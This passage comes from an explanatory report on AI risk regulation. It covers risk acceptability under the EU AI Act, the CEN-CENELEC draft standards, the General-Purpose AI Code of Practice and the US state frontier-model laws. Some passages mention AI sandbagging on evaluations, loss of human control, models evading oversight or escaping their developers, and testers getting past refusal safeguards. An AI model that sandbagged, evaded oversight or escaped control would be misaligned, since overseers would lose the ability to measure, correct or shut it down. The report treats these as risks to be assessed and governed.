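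Teichmann also differs from Fraser and Bello y Villarino on the state of the art, treating it as a standard that rises over time. Once engineers know how to remove a bias, a provider can no longer call it acceptable. Fraser and Bello y Villarino worry that the standard could also fall. They point to Google, which announced in early 2023 that it would "recalibrate" the level of risk it accepted from AI to keep up with OpenAI. If the state of the art means what leading firms do, a commercial race between them could lower the legal standard for everyone. Teichmann's reading is safer because technical knowledge is rarely lost, but it requires a regulator who can tell what is technically possible without asking the industry.

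### Can a company trade rights against costs?

Of the 40 wrongful rejections, which the calculations so far have counted equally, 24 fall on a group that makes up only a fifth of the applicants. The retraining could change that imbalance in different ways.

In one version, it prevents 22 wrongful rejections inside the group and 8 outside it. That leaves 2 among the group's 400 qualified applicants and 8 among the other 1,600, or 0.5 percent of each. In another version, it prevents 14 inside the group and all 16 outside, so the ten people still wrongly rejected each year all belong to the group. Both versions prevent 30 rejections for €300,000, so if the average loss is the same, they rate equally under the negligence formula and ALARP, even though all the remaining errors in the second fall on one group.

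Civil-society groups raised the underlying problem early. In *Evaluating the Risk of AI Systems to Human Rights* (2021), ECNL, a non-profit law centre in The Hague, noted that the Commission planned to regulate AI through risk, although it had linked AI's main risks to the rules that protect fundamental rights. ECNL wanted any assessment to start from the rights at stake.

There are good reasons for that order. Drivers accept a small chance of injury partly because they get to use the roads, but a wrongly rejected applicant gets little from the money a university saves on admissions staff. A right is also supposed to protect people even when protecting them is inconvenient, which it could not do if a large enough saving for others cancelled it. Finally, *L* leaves out some of the harm. If an applicant suffers discrimination and then finds an equally good place, the loss in the calculation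 above is zero, even though the program treated that person unfairly.

Rights law does weigh interests, but by a different method. Under Article 52 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, a law may limit most rights if it respects their essence and the limit is necessary and proportionate to a legitimate aim. Courts usually ask in turn whether the aim is legitimate, whether the measure helps to achieve it, whether a less harmful measure would do as well, and whether the harm is excessive in relation to the aim. EU rules on indirect discrimination work similarly. If a practice puts an ethnic group at a particular disadvantage, whoever uses it must show that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim.

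Suppose the group in the example is an ethnic minority. Handling applications quickly is a legitimate aim, and the program helps to achieve it. The defence is weak at the third step, because the first version of the retraining would do the same job with far less harm to the group, and the company can object only to its cost. In *Hill and Stapleton* (1998), a case about sex discrimination at work, the EU's Court of Justice held that an employer cannot justify discrimination solely because avoiding it would cost more. If a court applied the same principle here, €10,000 per rejection would not by itself justify the discrimination, whatever the value of *L*.

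The two methods can therefore work together, with discrimination law ruling out some residual risks and a test such as ALARP applying to the rest. Teichmann similarly argues that leftover bias that causes systematic discrimination would probably be unacceptable under Article 9 because it conflicts with the right to equal treatment. Pavlidis (2026), in *The EU AI Act and the Rights-Based Approach to Technological Governance*, also describes the Act as a risk-based framework with fundamental rights at its center.

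A dividing line of this kind is harder to apply to a company's data than to define. If the program wrongly rejects ten people a year, an even spread would put two of them in the group. If the company found four, it could not tell from one year's figures whether the program was biased or the difference was due to chance.

### Who makes the judgement

A court that applies the proportionality test hears both sides and publishes its reasons. Under Article 9, the company makes the first judgement itself, before anyone has complained, and records it in a file it does not have to show applicants. An authority or a court may disagree later. Smuha and Yeung object in *The European Union's AI Act* that many of the Act's main provisions leave critical regulatory tasks to providers "without adequate oversight".

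Fraser and Bello y Villarino had hoped to prevent this. They wanted the people whom a system affects to have a say in how much risk is acceptable, and a regulator with political legitimacy to issue detailed guidance. They doubted that standards bodies could fill that role, because their members are mostly industry insiders with little experience of human rights. Civil-society groups often can't afford to take part, don't meet the membership rules, or have little influence once they join. The remedies they discuss include public money for participants and a central office to support them. If the standards still failed to protect fundamental rights, the Commission could write its own specifications.

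Fraser and Bello y Villarino don't explain how their proposal would turn public input into a limit. Applicants from the disadvantaged group might reject any difference in error rates, while others might care more about a quick decision, and somebody would have to choose between them. Consultation would still bring out objections that a company's engineers might never think of.

Parliament's draft would have involved outsiders, where relevant, in judging whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Without that clause, the admissions company can decide that 40 wrongful rejections are acceptable, 24 of them in one group, without consulting any applicants. The draft European standard on risk management doesn't settle the question either, because its drafters declined to set acceptable levels of risk.

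## How are standards bodies turning the duty into a method?

Article 9 obliges the admissions company to estimate its risks and to test the program against thresholds, but it doesn't specify how to do either. EU product laws have mostly worked this way since 1985. The legislature writes "essential requirements" and leaves the technical detail to European standards, which private organisations draft. For AI, those organisations are CEN and CENELEC, two associations of national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN. In June 2021 they set up a joint committee, JTC 21, to do this work.

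### From a request to a presumption

The European Commission described the procedure in February 2026 in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission starts by sending the standards bodies a formal request. It sent the first one on AI in 2023, before the Act was law, and replaced it in 2025. Experts appointed by the national bodies then write the standards in working groups. Seven Commission officials observe the work, explain the law and comment on drafts, but they don't write the text or vote on it.

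Once JTC 21 has a full draft, it opens a public enquiry. National standards bodies from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, collect comments, which anyone may send. The committee then revises the text, the national bodies vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.

A published standard has legal effect only after the Commission cites it by publishing a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Before doing so, the Commission checks the standard against the Act and its own request for the standard. It can refuse to cite a standard, but it cannot rewrite the technical content. After citation, the European Parliament or a member state can still object, and the Commission must then decide whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the reference.

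Citation makes the text a *harmonised standard* with legal force. According to the European Commission's summary of Article 40 in its request, the law presumes that a high-risk system meets the requirements covered by a cited standard if it conforms to that standard. The admissions company may use its own method instead, but it must then convince the authorities that the method is good enough. If it follows the standard, an authority that disagrees has to show what is wrong, so few companies will choose another method without a strong reason.

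If there is no cited standard, the company has to work from the text of the Act. As a fallback, Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications*, its own technical rules that carry the same presumption of conformity. The Commission said in its February reply that it had no plans to do so. It preferred to fill gaps with guidance and would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate.

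In October 2026 the Commission proposed changing the whole EU system for developing standards. According to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026), the proposal would set clearer deadlines, clarify when common specifications may be used in place of standards, and let companies rely on interim documents until a full standard is ready. The Commission expects the average time to develop a standard to fall from six years to four. Parliament and the Council still have to agree, so the first AI standards will probably be finished under the current rules.

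### The draft standard on risk management

The draft standard meant for Article 9 is prEN 18228. Its May version, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), builds on product-safety standards, especially those for medical devices. It breaks each risk into a chain of four parts, and the online catalogue iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management* reprints the definitions. A *hazard* is a potential source of harm. A *risk scenario* is, in effect, the course of events through which the hazard reaches people. A *hazardous situation* is a circumstance that exposes them to it. *Harm* is damage to their health or an interference with their fundamental rights.

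Suppose the admissions program misreads vocational diplomas because its training data contained very few of them. That flaw is the hazard. In one scenario, the university advertises to vocational colleges and more of their students apply. The hazardous situation arises whenever the program scores one of these applications, and the harm is a wrongful rejection.

Splitting the risk this way helps with the estimate. The draft's definition of risk includes both the chance that people are exposed to a hazardous situation and the possibility of avoiding or limiting the harm. The company can therefore estimate the probability of harm in two steps:

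*P*(harm) = *P*(exposure) × *P*(harm, given exposure)

Suppose 100 of the 400 qualified applicants in the disadvantaged group hold a vocational diploma, and the program wrongly rejects 24 of them. The probability of exposure is 0.25 and the probability of harm given exposure is 0.24. Multiplying them gives the 6 percent that the company had already measured. The two factors have different remedies. More vocational records in the training data would lower the probability of harm given exposure. Sending every vocational application straight to an admissions officer would bring the probability of exposure close to zero, though the officers would also make some mistakes.

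Severity is harder to express as a number, and the draft doesn't require one. A provider may grade the consequences in words, which suits harms such as discrimination but makes it harder to compare two companies' assessments.

The provider compares each risk estimate with its acceptability criteria, then applies what the draft calls a hierarchy of risk control. Article 9 already contains such an order, starting with design changes. The provider verifies that its measures work and evaluates what remains of each risk. The draft then covers the *overall residual risk* in a separate chapter, with separate criteria. Without that step, a company that allows up to 12 wrongful rejections from each fault could find four faults that cause ten each and accept them all without considering whether 40 in total is too many.

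The draft goes further on fundamental rights than older safety standards did. It counts interference with a right as harm even if the person suffers no detriment and never finds out, so an applicant who suffers discrimination but loses no earnings still counts as harmed.

The draft also distinguishes *absolute* rights, which allow no exceptions even in an emergency, from *qualified* rights, which permit interference under legal conditions. A provider could hardly set a tolerable rate of breaches for an absolute right. The draft also identifies rights that private companies, and not only states, have a legal responsibility to protect, such as those under data protection and anti-discrimination law, both of which matter to the admissions company. Annex C gives guidance on turning these distinctions into criteria, but it is "informative", which means that a company can conform to the standard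 without following it.

The draft also supports one reading of the disputed term "state of the art". According to a note to its definition, the term embodies what people currently and generally accept as good practice, which is close to the reading that Fraser and Bello y Villarino found in medical devices.

### Criteria without levels

The central choice in prEN 18228 is to let providers decide how much risk is acceptable. Its opening clause on scope requires them to set objective criteria for acceptable risk, but the document "does not specify acceptable risk levels".

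Two companies could test the same admissions program against different criteria. One might require the average rate of wrongful rejection to stay below 2.5 percent, and the other might require the rate to stay below 1 percent in every group of applicants. A program that wrongly rejects 2 percent of qualified applicants on average, and 6 percent in one group, would pass at the first company and fail at the second. Both criteria are objective in the sense that anyone with the data can check them, but an objective criterion can still be far too lenient.

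The Act does not specify who decides what is acceptable, and the draft lets the provider decide. If the Commission cites the standard in this form, the first company could follow every step, approve its own 2.5 percent limit and claim the presumption of conformity. An authority could still challenge the limit as inconsistent with Article 9, and discrimination law would apply in any case. But the authority would have to build its own argument under Article 9, because neither the law nor the standard sets a figure it could cite.

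The draft adopts an existing definition of acceptable risk as the level accepted in a given context "based on the current values of society". This leaves the provider with the awkward task of deciding what those values are. The draft defines consultation and describes it as useful when setting criteria. It also allows "proxies", such as advocacy groups or ombudspersons, to speak for the people a system may affect. This goes some way towards the outside involvement that Parliament wanted in Article 9 but did not get.

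There are good reasons to leave the levels out. No single figure could suit every use, a problem the legislature also faced, and a committee of technical experts has no mandate to make such a political choice. The committee is better placed to make companies set a limit in writing beforehand and support it with evidence, so that an inspector can hold them to it. Stricter rules for particular uses can follow, because the draft says that other standards or regulations may require specific methods. ISO 14971, the medical device standard, also leaves acceptable levels to the manufacturer, and companies have worked with it for many years.

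The comparison with medical devices supports the defence only partly. Device makers can take many of their limits from more specialised standards, for example on how much electric current may leak from a machine. Makers of admissions software have no comparable source, so they must rely more on the general standard. The defence is also stronger against a universal number than against other constraints. A standard could require every provider to set a criterion for each affected group, or to compare its program with human decision-makers, without specifying a number.

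The Commission will have to take a position when it reviews the final text. Its checklist, which predates the AI standards, calls for requirements clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices. A criterion that each company writes for itself is unlikely to meet that test unless the rules for writing it are strict. About a dozen officials reviewed all the AI drafts in February 2025 and found that the level of detail in the technical requirements was among the main problems.

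### What the Commission has cited so far

prEN 18228 was still a draft in early December 2026. It entered its public enquiry on 7 May 2026, almost 15 months later than the enquiry date in iTeh Standards' catalogue. The catalogue lists publication for 30 March 2027. The draft relies on another standard, on logging, transparency and human oversight, that was also unfinished in May.

The quality management standard, EN 18286, is further along. Its citation in the Official Journal made it the first harmonised standard under the AI Act. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication on 30 July, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) records the citation on 14 October, through Implementing Decision 2026/2274. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) confirms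 this and reports that the Commission announced the step on 19 October. iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) lists the standard as "not harmonized", but that entry reflects the position in June, when the vote on it closed.

About eleven weeks passed between the announcement of publication and the citation. If prEN 18228 is published on schedule and the Commission takes as long to cite it, providers will have a cited standard in mid-June 2027, less than six months before the postponed duties for hiring, education and similar systems begin in December. A difficult dispute over acceptability could take up much of that time.

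EN 18286 doesn't fill the gap in the meantime, because it serves a different article, Article 17. That article requires a provider to run a *quality management system*, the procedures and responsibilities that keep its products in line with the law. CMS's *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation* describes how the draft translated the article into controls that a company can implement and audit. The 2025 draft covers management's duties, the supply chain, system changes and the reporting of serious incidents, among other things. At the admissions company, EN 18286 would settle who handles a complaint from the university and who approves a new version of the program, while prEN 18228 would govern how the company estimates how many students the new version will wrongly reject.

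EN 18286 also requires action on risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, but its presumption of conformity with Article 17 doesn't extend to Article 9. A provider can now use a standard to show that it is well organised, but the method for the risk assessment central to that organisation is still under discussion.

### Why the existing frameworks don't fill the gap

Many companies already follow a standard on AI or risk and would like it to count towards compliance. The obvious candidate is ISO/IEC 42001, a 2023 international standard for AI management systems. The Commission examined it for Article 17 and ruled it unsuitable, citing "foundational differences" over the concept of risk and the purpose of the management system. According to Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*, the first warning came in May 2024, when the EU's AI Office indicated that the standard didn't fully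 match the Act.

The disagreement over risk goes back to ISO 31000, a general guide to risk management, which defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives. An organisation using it assesses risks to its own objectives, such as profit or reputation. For the admissions company, losing the university's contract is a risk, but forty wrongful rejections that nobody notices may hardly count as one unless fairness is among its objectives. The European draft excludes "risk faced by organizations" and covers risks to the applicants instead.

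ISO/IEC 42001 also makes companies assess the consequences of their AI for individuals and society, so it is less inward-looking than that contrast suggests. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard on quality. It found that neither standard covers the article's requirements to report serious incidents, communicate with the authorities and have a strategy for legal compliance that includes conformity assessment. ISO/IEC 42001 also lets a company choose which of its many controls to apply. BSI has a commercial interest in new standards because its group sells certification, but the missing items are easy to check against the Act.

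The American counterpart is the AI Risk Management Framework, which the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in 2023. It covers harm to people and society, and a European provider could borrow its methods for finding and measuring risks. But it is voluntary, and it isn't a European standard that the Commission could cite, so a company that used it instead of prEN 18228 would lose the prospect of a legal presumption. Like prEN 18228, it also leaves each organisation to decide how much risk is acceptable.

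This separation may become less strict, because the Commission's October proposal would allow more use of outside technical specifications, subject to conditions and safeguards. That could help companies avoid duplicate paperwork, provided the Commission doesn't accept the organisation-centred idea of risk that it has just rejected.

### Private authors of public rules

In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), a dispute over stone used in an Irish building, the EU's Court of Justice held that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law even though private bodies write it. The court also expected the Commission to monitor the drafting in detail. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), a case about access to standards for toys and other products, it found an overriding public interest in disclosing such standards. The rulings raise the question of how far a private committee can keep its work private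 when the resulting standard will have legal force.

Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, has complained that the committee JTC 21 publishes neither minutes nor a list of participants. In its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025), the European Commission answered that transparency is a key principle of standard-setting and part of the code of conduct, which the chair reminds participants of at each meeting. But when participants use information from outside the official minutes, the code bars them from revealing other participants' identities or employers without consent. Even the Commission can see only which national body appointed each expert.

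The two sides also disagree about who dominates the committee. Of the 143 members the Observatory counted, 55 percent represented companies or consultancies, 16 percent academia and 9 percent civil society, according to *Big Tech's influence on EU AI standards raises concerns*. The Commission cites a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025, in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. Part of the difference may come from the categories, since a self-employed consultant could count as a business interest in the first figure and as an independent in the second. The questionnaire result also depends on who replied, and neither figure measures influence over the text.

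Groups representing small firms, workers and consumers also have a role in writing the standards. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, leads the working group responsible for both EN 18286 and prEN 18228. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer organisation ANEC has experts in every working group. In CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026), ANEC reports that it contributed to EN 18286 from the beginning and pushed for clear requirements. These groups can argue for changes, but it is the national standards bodies that vote on the standards. EU grants average €1.37 million a year for ANEC and €366,000 for the trade unions, which has to cover their work on standards for all kinds of products. The Commission acknowledges that long procedures and the cost of taking part still hold such groups back.

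The Commission defends a strong role for industry, arguing that standards need technical expertise and that companies are their main users. This argument is reasonable for a test of software accuracy but much weaker for deciding how much discrimination is tolerable, where engineers have no special authority. Because prEN 18228 leaves out acceptable levels, a committee with many industry members does not make that decision for the whole of Europe. Each provider makes it instead, with even less outside participation.

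Access to the texts is another obstacle. DIN (2026) sells its bilingual draft of EN 18286 from €149.80, although the Greek standards body has put the text of CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025) on its website. The price might matter to a student group that wants to comment on several drafts, though not to a large company. The October proposal would write the 2024 ruling into legislation and create free repositories for standards developed under EU law.

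Free access to a finished standard comes too late for anyone who wants to change it, so the remaining dispute is about drafts and minutes. The Commission argues that a standard becomes part of EU law only when it is cited, so the 2024 ruling doesn't cover the preparatory papers. It adds that disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell standards. In April 2026 the ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, was more cautious. The European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* notes that the court took no position on whether the public interest extends to agendas, minutes and lists of participants.

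Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) records a finding of no maladministration, meaning the Commission hadn't broken its duties. But two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) called for more openness. Publication of prEN 18228 is planned for March 2027, so the Commission has about four months to act on that request if outsiders are to see how the committee settles the rules on acceptable risk.

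## What must the developers of frontier models assess?

The admissions company probably built its program on a language model from a much larger firm. That firm can't list its model's purposes as neatly as the company can, because other customers use it to write code, draft contracts and plan holidays. The EU's AI Act therefore has separate rules for general-purpose models. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, most providers must document their models for the businesses that build on them. Only providers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce risk.

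The Act calls frontier models "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". A *systemic risk* comes specifically from the abilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market, and can spread at scale through the products that other firms build on them. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Act presumes that models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations are in this group, and the Commission can designate others, for example after an alert from a scientific panel.

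### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55* lists four duties. The provider must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour. It must "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level" from the model's development, sale or use. It must report serious incidents to the European AI Office without undue delay. And it must protect the model and the computers that hold it against cyberattacks.

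This text is much shorter than Article 9 and leaves more open. It contains no criterion for acceptable risk and no rule about when a provider must keep a model off the market.

Both are in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, a voluntary code that the Commission published on 10 July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and other independent experts wrote its chapter on safety and security. A company that signs the chapter must write a safety framework, which sets out the risks it tests for and when it will act. Before it releases a model, it must identify the systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable. If they aren't, it must add safeguards and repeat these steps. During training and after release, it runs lighter tests at points chosen in advance, such as whenever the computing power used for training reaches a certain level.

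### From a list of risks to an estimate

Signatories must always assess four risks. The first is that the model makes it much easier to build or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Loss of control* means that people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down the model. *Cyber offence* means that the model enables large and sophisticated cyberattacks, for instance on critical infrastructure. *Harmful manipulation* means that it helps someone distort the beliefs or behaviour of large groups or powerful decision-makers.

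The developer must also look for other risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole, but its assessment keeps only those that meet the Act's definition of systemic. Suppose the language model undervalues vocational diplomas, and hundreds of universities use programs built on it. The harm would be widespread, but the developer could argue that it isn't systemic because weaker models have the same bias, so the risk does not come specifically from advanced abilities. The developer would then leave the bias out of its assessment, while the admissions company would have to deal with it under Article 9.

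For each risk on the list, the company writes scenarios of how it could cause harm. It gathers outside evidence, such as past incidents, forecasts and interviews with experts, and then tests the model itself. These tests should show what the model can do at its best, so the testers give it tools, more computing time or extra training, which is called *elicitation*. The testers must match the skill of the people likely to misuse the model, and they must guard against *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately performs badly on a test. Samwald and colleagues suggest allowing at least 20 business days for most evaluations. Independent outsiders must also test the model, unless it is about as safe as one the company has already assessed, or the company searched early and found nobody qualified.

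A test result alone does not show how much risk a model poses. If the model can write working attack code, the harm depends on who would use it, against whom, and how quickly the defenders would respond. The company traces these steps through *risk modelling*, then estimates the probability and severity of the harm.

A company may give its risk estimate in numbers, such as a 1 to 2 percent chance of damage between €500 million and €1 billion, or it may just call the risk "moderate", which is one of the Code's own examples. But a company could use "moderate" for both a 1 percent chance of €1 billion in damage and a 10 percent chance of €10 million in damage, even though the expected loss is €10 million in the first case and €1 million in the second. An official who reads the word in two successive reports can't tell whether the newer model is more dangerous.

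One argument for allowing estimates in words is that nobody has a long record of AI disasters from which to calculate a rate, and a precise figure could suggest knowledge that the company doesn't have. The Code also limits this freedom by requiring estimation methods that are at least "state of the art". In the draft European standard for high-risk systems, that term means generally accepted good practice. Samwald and colleagues define it more strictly, as the forefront of research, which "goes beyond best practice". If researchers develop a credible way to quantify a risk, a signatory that still writes "moderate" may therefore fall short of the Code, even if all its rivals do the same.

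### Tiers, margins and the decision to release

The Code sets no limit on any of these risks. Each company writes its own acceptance criteria and has to justify them in its framework. For the four standard risks, the criteria must include *systemic risk tiers*, levels defined mainly by what a model can do. The tiers must be measurable and include at least one that the model hasn't reached. In the framework, the company also describes the safeguards required at each tier and estimates when it will have a model that passes the highest tier its models have reached so far.

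Suppose a developer that sells access to its model over the internet defines two tiers of ability to carry out cyberattacks. A model reaches Tier 1 if it can take over a small, poorly defended test network without human help in at least 20 percent of attempts. It reaches Tier 2 if it can do the same to a large, well-defended network. The developer's new model succeeds in 60 percent of attempts on the small network, so it has reached Tier 1. It succeeds in only 4 of 50 attempts, or 8 percent, on the large network, so it hasn't reached Tier 2.

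The developer has to include a *safety margin* when it compares 8 percent with 20 percent, because the model may improve after the test, the testers may not have brought out its full ability, and users may get round the safeguards. It decides to treat any result above 10 percent as if the model had reached Tier 2.

The developer might then justify the release in writing as follows. In the main scenario, a criminal gang uses the model to lock hospital computers and demand a ransom. The model could help a gang attack a small clinic, so the developer applies its Tier 1 safeguards. It has trained the model to refuse requests for attacks, a second program screens for such requests, and staff close suspicious accounts. Hired testers got past these safeguards in only 3 of 200 tries. An attack on a large hospital would take Tier 2 ability, which the model lacks even after allowing for the margin.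 The developer rates the remaining risk "moderate", which is acceptable under its framework, and releases the model. It adds that the argument would no longer hold if new software tools raised the success rate above 10 percent, or if somebody published a reliable way around the safeguards.

An official at the AI Office could object that 50 attempts are too few. At the usual 95 percent confidence level, four successes in 50 are compatible with a true success rate as high as 19 percent. Chance alone could therefore account for nearly the whole margin between 8 and 20 percent, which is supposed to cover other uncertainties too. If the developer ran 500 attempts and again succeeded in 8 percent, the upper limit would fall to about 11 percent.

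It would be harder to object to where a developer sets its tiers. A rival could set its own Tier 2 at 50 percent and use half of that as its margin. It could then apply only Tier 1 safeguards when releasing a model that succeeds in 24 percent of attempts, while the first developer would have to add stronger safeguards or hold such a model back. Both companies would have measurable tiers and a margin. The requirement to have an unreached tier also doesn't settle where a company must stop. When a model passes Tier 2, the company has to define a Tier 3, but it decides where to set each tier.

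The company must explain why its tiers keep both the individual risks and the overall systemic risk acceptable. A tier that no plausible model could reach for ten years would be hard to defend. This requirement is stricter than what the draft standard for high-risk systems imposes on the admissions company, because the AI Office receives the explanation without having to ask.

If the company concludes that a risk is unacceptable, or foresees that it soon will be, it must take whatever steps are necessary, such as restricting or cancelling the release or recalling the model. It must then add safeguards and repeat the assessment. The rule covers developing and using a model as well as selling it, so a signatory might in principle have to interrupt the training of an unreleased model.

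### What the AI Office and the public receive

The company gives the AI Office a *Model Report* by the time it releases the model. The report contains the justification, all relevant test results and at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can interpret the results for themselves. It also includes any available reports from outside testers and the company's plans for developing the model over the next six months. The company may not black out passages unless national security law requires it to.

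The Office doesn't have to approve the report before the model goes on sale. If it believes the company is acting in good faith, it can accept the full report up to 15 business days late, provided it gets an interim version containing the main justification. Unlike a drug company, the developer in the example could release its model based on 50 attempts, and an official might not question that number until several weeks later.

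For its most capable models, the company must normally update the report at least every six months. It must also update the report when it has reason to think the justification no longer holds. If it deliberately changes the model in a way that affects the justification, such as by giving the model access to new tools, it must finish the new assessment before customers get the change.

The public sees much less. A signatory publishes summaries of its framework and its reports only "if and insofar as necessary to assess and/or mitigate systemic risks", and it can leave out sensitive commercial information. It need not publish a summary for a model that is *similarly safe or safer* than an earlier one, meaning the new model scores no higher on relevant tests and raises no materially different scenarios. The earlier model must usually have gone through the full assessment, but one on sale before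 the Code's publication can also serve as the comparison, unless there are reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable.

The Code also specifies Article 55's duties on security and incidents. A signatory must protect its model against insiders, outside groups roughly equivalent to ten experienced hackers with several months and up to €1 million to spend, and any other attackers it expects. The duty lapses if the model is less capable than one that anybody can already download. After a serious incident involving its model, the company must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days, a serious cybersecurity breach within five, a death within ten and other serious harm within fifteen.

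### What signing the Code proves

Signing the Code commits a company to following it but doesn't show that the company has assessed anything. If the company then follows the Code, it can use that to demonstrate compliance with Article 55. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* says such companies will have less administrative work and more legal certainty than if they demonstrated compliance another way. But Samwald and colleagues state that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. Only a harmonised standard creates a legal presumption of compliance, and EN 18286, the first one under the AI Act, doesn't cover Article 55. The Commission could therefore accept that the developer in the example had followed every step of the Code and still decide that its assessment didn't meet Article 55.

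A provider can refuse to sign the Code without breaking the law, but if it follows neither the Code nor a standard, it must show the Commission "alternative adequate means of compliance", which Article 55 doesn't describe. As of September 2026, the Commission listed 21 companies that had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list, so they must still comply with Article 55 but don't have to use the Code's tiers, margins and reports.

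The Commission gained its enforcement powers over these models on 2 August 2026. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that the Commission can demand information, obtain access to a model or order a recall, and that providers have until August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, according to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance website. Providers can be fined for breaching the Act, but not simply for departing from the voluntary code. However, a signatory that ignored its own framework would lose its main evidence that it had complied with the Act.

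### Three states with one template

Three American states have written similar duties directly into law. In September 2025 California's governor signed SB 53, which has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that December and a rewritten version on 27 March 2026, according to Pozza, Scott and White's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027, although Illinois delays some duties by a year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes all three laws as sharing a core template.

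**Who is covered.** The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as a broad, general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. That is ten times the EU's threshold. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a *frontier developer*. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, had revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. New York and Illinois use the same thresholds, but New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, and it exempts academic research at the state's universities.

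The most important duties fall only on large developers. A start-up with $50 million in revenue that trained a model above the threshold would have to publish basic facts about the model, report serious incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it would not need a safety framework. The civil penalty clauses in all three laws also refer only to large developers, so it is unclear what would happen if the start-up ignored its duties.

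The laws share a two-part definition of catastrophic risk. First, there must be a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Second, the model must do one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft "with no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision"; or escape the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes risks from information already publicly available in much the same form and from lawful activity by the federal government. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as property damage.

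This definition is narrower than the EU's list and doesn't include election manipulation. A thousand ransom attacks costing $5 million each would do $5 billion of damage, but no single incident would come near the threshold. The hospital scenario may fall outside the definition for another reason, even if the attack kills more than 50 people. If a gang chooses the target and directs the model at every stage, the attack has human supervision, so under a literal reading of the clause on cyberattacks it isn't a catastrophic risk. The developer would have to plan for a model that attacks the hospital on its own, but not for one that a gang directs in this way.

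A large developer must write a safety framework, post it on its website and comply with it. The framework must cover ten topics, including the thresholds the developer uses to identify dangerous abilities, the safeguards it applies, how it reviews both before release, its use of outside assessors, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. The developer must also explain how it manages risks from models that only its own staff use, including models that might evade oversight. It must review the framework every year, and if it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

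When a developer releases a new frontier model, it must publish a transparency report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the involvement of outside evaluators. It may remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it safely can. In the EU the developer might not have to publish a summary, so the public may learn more under the state laws, even though the AI Office learns more than any state agency.

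The states differ in the detail they expect. California requires a framework that describes how the company "approaches" each topic, while the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires it to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each one. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires the summaries to be machine-readable. The Illinois duty to have a framework starts only in January 2028, but the text doesn't set a similarly late start for the report that summarises the assessments made under that framework. This gap is less odd because California already requires such a framework.

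Large developers must send the state summaries of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. The summaries go to the Office of Emergency Services in California, a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York, and the emergency management agency in Illinois. Developers can choose another reasonable schedule by writing to the California office, but the New York office must agree to any change. The laws exempt the summaries from public records requests. The summaries matter because a company may use its strongest model internally for months before selling it, and a duty that began only at release would miss that period.

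Developers must also report *critical safety incidents*. California allows 15 days after discovery, while New York and Illinois allow 72 hours once the developer has good reason to believe that an incident has occurred. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require developers to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The definition of an incident is also narrow. The theft of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour) counts only if it leads to death or injury. Signatories to the EU Code must report a serious breach of this kind within five days even if nobody is hurt.

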